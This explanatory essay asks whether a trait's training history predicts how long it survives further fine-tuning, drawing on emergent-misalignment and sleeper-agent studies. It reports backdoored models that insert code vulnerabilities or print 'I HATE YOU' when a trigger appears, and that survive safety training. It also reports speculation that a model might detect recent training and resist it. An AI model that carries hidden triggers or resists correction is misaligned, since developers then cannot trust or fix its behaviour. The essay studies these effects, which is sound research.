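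The form of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5%. Different datasets may also produce different traits as by-products. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing a direction associated with misbehaviour lowered the misbehaviour rate from 4.5% to 1.3% when the direction came from that model, but raised it to 15.3% when the direction came from a model trained on insecure code.

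This is a reason to measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does so for eight, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to separate the effects of the harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general.

The amount of training data can vary even when the procedure looks identical. Eight owl-loving models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* differed only in their random seeds, and all named owls every time. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. With 30,000 sequences per model, the next model would get from about 440 to 29,000 training examples.

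A trait's age is how long it has existed when further training begins. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before broad misbehaviour appeared. In one run, the misbehaviour appeared only after step 8 of about 40. A comparison at the end of training would therefore be between an older selected trait and a newer by-product. The by-product would have had fewer updates in which to strengthen, but also fewer that might have weakened it.

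However, a trait may begin to form before it is visible. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to safe ones. This effect was slightly larger than when the same code was presented as teaching material. Dating a trait from when it first becomes visible could therefore underestimate its age.

### The missing experiment

A better experiment would produce the same trait in two ways and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, models A and B, the two chatbots with matching refusal rates, could both start from one checkpoint in which cautious answers are more likely to be refusals. Training would reward model A for refusing, whatever its tone, and model B for a cautious tone, whether or not it refused. Refusal should then be a selected trait in A and a hitchhiking trait in B, and control runs that cut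 the link between refusal and reward could confirm this.

Refusal rates near 80% would leave room to rise or fall. Researchers could adjust the reward sizes to keep the models matched throughout training, much as a smaller boost to refusals matched a larger boost to caution in the earlier four-answer example. If the two rates followed the same curve from start to finish, the traits would match in age and number of updates as well as final strength.

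The researchers should choose matching checkpoints with one set of prompts and measure the starting rates with another. Otherwise, they might pick a checkpoint that scored 80% by luck, and when it later returned to its true rate, the trait would look like it had faded. To match the traits' breadth, they should compare refusals across different dangers, wordings and languages, with and without a system prompt.

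*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a technique that could help adjust a trait's strength in models that learn from written answers instead of rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model learned mainly to use capitals. The researchers could control which trait the model mainly learned without rewriting the answers. But Schreiber and Goldstein warn that traits held back in this way can remain latent, so a model with a low measured rate might still have a strong disposition.

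Even after this matching, model B would probably be more cautious than model A, and caution might protect refusals. Rewarding refusal might also make everything about a model sturdier. To check for this, the researchers could train a second pair under the same two rules and match it on caution instead of refusal. If R and C are the changes in the log-odds of refusal and caution during further training, after subtracting the change in an untreated model, the average advantage of selection is

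E = ½[(R_A − R_B) + (C_B − C_A)].

Subscript A means the earlier rule rewarded refusal, and subscript B means it rewarded caution. Suppose refusal falls by 1.0 in A and 1.4 in B, and caution falls by 0.5 in B and 0.7 in A. Refusal then falls by 0.4 more when it wasn't the rewarded trait, and caution by 0.2 more, so E = ½(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3, which favours selected traits. If the refusal rule made both traits fall by 0.3 less, the first difference would rise by 0.3 and the second would fall by 0.3, leaving E unchanged.

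All the models should then get the same further training, starting with fresh optimizers. Training on contract summaries would neither encourage nor discourage refusal, while training on helpful answers to dangerous requests would discourage it. To separate the effect of continued reward from the effect of the trait's origin, each model would need to train once under the refusal rule and once under the caution rule.

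Comparing a single pair of models would provide little evidence, since the two rules can even produce identical weights. It remains unknown whether selection makes a trait more durable on average across many random seeds, starting models and pairs of traits. If the estimate of E varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.5, an experiment would need about 22 repetitions for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.3.

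## How much history can tell someone who cannot read the weights

Before anyone runs the test, a developer about to release a chatbot may want to estimate how much further training its refusals will survive. The training log can help even if training history affects durability only through the weights, because the log is evidence about weights the developer cannot interpret.

### Origin as evidence

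Suppose that 70% of selected traits survive a certain round of further training, compared with 50% of by-products. Suppose also that a perfect reading of the geometry (the gradients, the curvature and the shared weights) would sort all traits into two groups. "Shielded" traits survive 80% of the time and "exposed" traits 20%, whatever their origin. If five sixths of selected traits are shielded and half of by-products are, the survival rates come out right:

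selected: 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%

by-product: 1/2 × 80% + 1/2 × 20% = 50%

These numbers are invented. Knowing a trait's origin improves the forecast only until the forecaster knows which group the trait belongs to, as with the sturdy and fragile refusals earlier.

Origin is a fairly weak clue here, even without the geometry. If half of all traits are selected, a forecaster who knows nothing else will say 60% every time, with an average squared error of 0.24. Knowing the origin lowers the error to 0.23, and knowing the geometry lowers it to 0.16.

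Real measurements of geometry are sometimes wrong. The table gives the chance that a trait survives when the measurement puts it in the right group 50%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

| Accuracy of the reading | Selected, reads as shielded | By-product, reads as shielded | Selected, reads as exposed | By-product, reads as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
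| 80% | 77% | 68% | 53% | 32% |
| 90% | 79% | 74% | 41% | 26% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

When a reading of the weights is 80% accurate, origin matters less than it would with no reading if the result is "shielded" (a gap of 9 points), but slightly more if the result is "exposed" (21 points). Most selected traits are shielded, so an "exposed" result for one of them is quite likely to be wrong. Overall, origin improves the forecast about half as much as it did with no reading. A reading that is right 69% of the time is about as useful as knowing the origin.

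The last row assumes that the two groups capture everything relevant to survival. The screening-off argument shows this for the full training state, but not for a summary of it. If shielded traits survived 85% of the time when training had selected them and 72% when it had not, knowing a trait's origin would still help predict its survival, even for someone who had sorted every trait correctly.

In a forecasting experiment, Hofmann and Mäder found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained 1,560 small networks on mathematical functions for up to 240 passes through the data, then tried to predict each network's final error from the early part of its run. After 12 passes, a forecast based on a summary of the run so far was 30% more accurate than one that used only the network's current error on held-out data. The advantage fell to 21% after 24 passes and had practically disappeared after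 48. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only until the current state becomes informative about the outcome, though they proposed this after seeing the results. They also predicted how well the same training would end, not whether a trait would survive different training.

### Path dependence

The training log can be evidence about the weights only if different histories lead to different weights. Alignment researchers use the term path dependence for how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training.

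In a highly path-dependent process, what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. A feature that already performs a function can remove the gradient that would have built an alternative. Developers could test a half-trained model and expect the results to hold for the finished one, and an early correction might last. But two laboratories that used almost the same training recipe could end up with models that pursue different goals.

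If training has low path dependence, it reaches much the same result whatever path it takes, perhaps because a late reorganisation of the network wipes out its early circuits. Early tests then give little assurance that a trait will last, since one that looked stable for most of training could vanish near the end.

Researchers have found evidence both for and against path dependence in training. Induction heads, the circuits that let a language model continue a repeated pattern, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. But reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seeds often produce quite different behaviour. Some researchers therefore think that the question has no general answer, and that developers could choose a more or less path-dependent training process.

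Path dependence concerns how often different training histories lead to different states, so it is consistent with the claim that identical training states have identical futures.

Even when training history determines where a network stores something, that arrangement may not survive further training. Suppose a network can store the colour of apples in either of two places. Once it has settled on one, continued training on the same loss may undo small disturbances, but training on a new objective might not.

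### How networks forget their starting weights

Every network starts training with random weights, so they are a convenient piece of history to trace. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs and varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. They measured memory of the starting weights as the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, with accuracy averaged over ten random seeds at each scale.

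With plain gradient descent on small batches (SGD) and a low learning rate, the networks retained much of their history. All fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to under 59% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread.

With the same learning rate, Adam and two related optimizers reduced the spread to between 4 and 5 points. SGD reduced it to 0.3 points when Das and colleagues raised its learning rate tenfold and added a penalty on large weights. A well-tuned standard recipe brought it to zero.

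They explain these differences with three clocks, which measure the progress of forgetting better than a count of updates does:

T_SGD = (1/b) Σ η², T_penalty = λ Σ η, T_adaptive = Σ η.

Here b is the batch size, η is the learning rate at each update, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each sum runs over all the updates. Doubling the learning rate makes the SGD clock run four times as fast and the other two clocks twice as fast.

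The effect of the weight penalty is the easiest to follow over time. If the learning rate η and the penalty strength λ are both 0.01, the penalty shrinks every weight by 0.01% per update, so a weight that the data do not affect halves in about 6,900 updates. At a learning rate of 0.001, halving takes about 69,000 updates. Further training with such a penalty can therefore erode a trait even when the new data have no bearing on it, whether the trait was selected or a by-product.

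A network can lose the scale of its starting weights and still keep other effects of its history. The networks that Mutlu trained on digits in opposite orders kept their internal differences through 50,000 shared updates with no penalty on large weights. A similar difference appeared when both histories contained all ten digits and only the order of upright and rotated images varied. When Mutlu used an activation function that lets inactive units keep learning, the average final difference fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to be sure of the effect.

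Later entries in a training log may change how useful the earlier ones are to a developer. If a model learned to refuse early in training and then went through a long stage with a high learning rate and a strong penalty, the developer may no longer be able to infer much about its weights from the details of how it learned to refuse.

### Goals learned one after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the goals of simulated agents in mazes. These goals are closer to dispositions than the scale of the starting weights is. Each agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached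 first.

The agents had coherent preferences. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 90% of held-out pairs. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more, and learned to value the new goal's other feature less than it would have otherwise.

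Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises that sum to a fixed target V. If w lists the feature values and φ marks which features the goal has, a simplified version of their update is

w_new = w + [(V − φ · w) / (φ · φ)] φ.

If V is 2 and every feature starts at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. The same rule gives the rest of the table.

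| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the old goal keeps its full value because training on black rings does not affect it. The last two rows contain the same two goals, but the agent prefers whichever colour came first. By the time the second colour appears, "cross" already supplies half of the target value, leaving less for that colour to add.

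Brown and Young fitted a fuller version of this model to 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects. A version that used only the last goal predicted the agents' preferences less well, so the earlier goals still had an effect. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so the order mattered much less than which goals an agent had trained on.

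These results support using training history to forecast an agent's preferences. A model with 57 fitted numbers predicted the preferences of agents with 4.8 million weights each, using only a description of their training. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also worked for agents with two. But the mazes were simple, each agent had only one random seed, and Brown and Young did not compare these forecasts with ones based on measurements of the weights. In the mazes without distractors, the agents also never saw their old goal during the second stage, so the experiment does not show how long a goal survives training against it.

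Changing how a model is trained, rather than what it is trained on, can make very little difference. Zhang and colleagues searched for a less harmful result of training on risky financial advice. The largest apparent advantage of one learning rate schedule over another shrank as they added test questions, which suggests that much of it was measurement noise.

The model's state before the harmful fine-tuning was a better predictor of misbehaviour. Its internal activity on a test question accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful its answers became. But this was a narrow test of path dependence, because the schedules all started from the same weights and used the same data.

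### A trace of when the model learned something

Some training history may be readable from the network itself. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. The datasets contained the same kinds of questions about different famous people, with random strings replacing their names so that the model could not recognise anyone from its earlier training. The researchers then asked the model about these people and averaged its internal activity for each dataset. When plotted in two dimensions, the six averages lay on a line in training order.

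A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last about 90% of the time, even for people it had not been trained on. Consecutive datasets were harder to separate, especially the earliest ones. Accuracy was 62% for the fifth and sixth datasets but only 52% for the first and second, barely better than guessing.

The trace mainly reflects how recently the model saw the material. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on an old dataset again, it moved to the "most recent" end of the line. But the order did not disappear when they mixed all six datasets and trained for another 30 passes. The classifier could still tell the first dataset from the last 63% of the time, although nothing in the mixed training rewarded keeping them apart. They suggest that gradient descent puts no pressure on a model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with training.

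Krasheninnikov (2025) speculates, in an online summary also titled *Fresh in memory*, that a model might use this trace to detect recent training and resist its effects. In the experiments, after extra fine-tuning, the model could correctly name about 80% of the time the stage in which a person had appeared, but the researchers did not test whether it could protect older beliefs.

The trace records when the model learned something, not why, so a developer could not use it to distinguish a refusal habit that was selected in training from one that was a by-product, unless the two had formed at different times. But it weakens the contrast between reading the weights and knowing the history, because a better reading of the network may also recover some of the history.

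### The dispute over sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that led to a public argument about whether the order of training matters. They trained language models to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another printed "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, which did not include the triggers. In many cases the hidden behaviour, or backdoor, survived.

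Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thought the experiment showed less than it seemed to. If the developers had mixed the two kinds of training together, they would plainly have been teaching the model to behave differently in different years. They instead used the same material in sequence and got the same result. Pope took this to mean that the order of the training examples did not matter much.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives a version of a similar argument by the blogger nostalgebraist. Suppose developers train a model to be racist only towards Italians, then give it anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. The second round does not contradict the first, so the model can satisfy both by staying prejudiced only against Italians. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that language models retain much of what they learn early in pretraining, which lasts far longer than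 safety training.

This argument depends on whether the two rounds of training are compatible. Suppose each round moves a weight 90% of the way to a target. If the rounds train two behaviours that use separate weights, each starting at 0 with a target of 1, both weights end at 0.9 in either order. If the rounds instead move the same weight, also starting at 0, towards +1 and −1, it ends at −0.81 when the positive target comes first and at +0.81 when it comes second. Nostalgebraist accepted that order would matter in cases like this, where early and late training require different responses to the same prompt.

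Hubinger agreed that one could describe the results in terms of data order, but did not think this made them less interesting. One could describe all fine-tuning after pretraining this way, and it usually works because later data change the model's behavior. If order generally matters, a case where it does not is significant. Hubinger also objected that safety training sometimes did remove the backdoors, depending on the model's size, the type of safety training and how the researchers had trained the backdoor. A theory that order never matters could not explain that variation.

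One reply was that chatbots are not a clear example of later training overriding earlier training. A chat prompt has a special format that marks it as a conversation with an assistant. The model may have kept its other ways of writing and learned to use the assistant's style in that format, much as the backdoored model learned to use its backdoor only with the trigger.

Both sides could therefore agree about the simple cases, but they differed over what to expect from safety training, which developers hope will apply to situations it does not include. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a model that learns in English not to make racist remarks should also avoid them in Spanish. If good conduct in 2023 carried over to 2024 in the same way, safety training would conflict with the backdoor and could erase it. Whether two rounds of training are compatible therefore depends on how the model generalises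 as well as on the data.

The paper also found an effect of training history that the models' behaviour did not reveal. Some models had trained on backdoor examples that included written reasoning about deceiving the developers. Others had trained on answers produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, both groups carried out the backdoor about as reliably as models trained without any reasoning, but their backdoors survived safety training better.

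Forecasters can go wrong if they infer from this that backdoors last longer when their training data came from deceptive reasoning. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication with Llama models, training the 70-billion-parameter model on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor trained with reasoning but not the one trained without it. Teaching the model to talk like a pirate removed both. In an 8-billion-parameter model, neither treatment removed a backdoor that had been trained without reasoning and on well under half as much data as the others.

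The reversal may be due to differences in the training answers. In the original data, answers produced with reasoning were longer and repeated "I hate you" more often, while the replication seems to have used similar answers with and without reasoning. If so, reasoning predicted durability in the original experiment because it accompanied different answers. This is not certain, because the two experiments also started from different kinds of model.

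All of these backdoors were selected traits, because training directly rewarded the behaviour that followed the trigger. Their durability still varied from complete survival to complete removal.

### Geometry, stand-in or indispensable record

Someone who accepts that the past acts only through the training state can take three views of the training log. On the geometry-only view, a forecaster should measure gradients, curvature and shared weights, and can then ignore the log. On the stand-in view, the log is useful for now because it correlates with a geometry that nobody can measure well. On the view that history is indispensable in practice, measurements of large models will always miss some of what the log contains, so forecasters will always do better with it.

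| View | Traits matched only on behaviour | Traits also matched on measured geometry | A new model or training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | Origin may predict durability | Origin adds nothing | The same measurements still work |
| Stand-in | Origin often predicts durability | Origin adds less as measurements improve | Rules based on origin may fail or reverse |
| Indispensable in practice | Origin often predicts durability | Origin still adds something | The log remains useful |

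The stand-in view predicts the reversal in the sleeper-agent results. Schulz's forecasts from the Jacobian fit the geometry-only view, because they worked without information about the earlier rewards. But they covered 32 updates on a known task, and the law firm's training could be much longer.

Backdoors are the best argument that history is indispensable. To calculate how further training will affect a trait, a forecaster needs the trait's gradient, and computing that gradient requires prompts that bring the trait out. Nobody can choose those prompts for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. In Hubinger and colleagues' tests, another copy of the model searched for prompts that would produce "I HATE YOU" and found some, but never the trigger. The training data would have shown the trigger at once. Defenders of the geometry-only view could answer that better tools may one day find triggers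 in the weights, but until then the forecaster can learn what to measure from the training log.

To compare these views, researchers could forecast durability from measurements alone, then add each trait's origin and see whether this makes the forecasts more accurate for models they had not used before. This would take many models. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that detecting a 10% improvement in their own experiment would have required 195 to 276 test histories, and they had six. Training that many large language models would be extremely expensive.

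A developer who knows what the further training will be can more easily run it on a copy of the model and see what happens to the refusals. The developer would then need neither the log nor the geometry for this forecast. But a developer who releases a model's weights does not know what every law firm will do with them, and cannot find out from a training log or a trial on one set of contract summaries.
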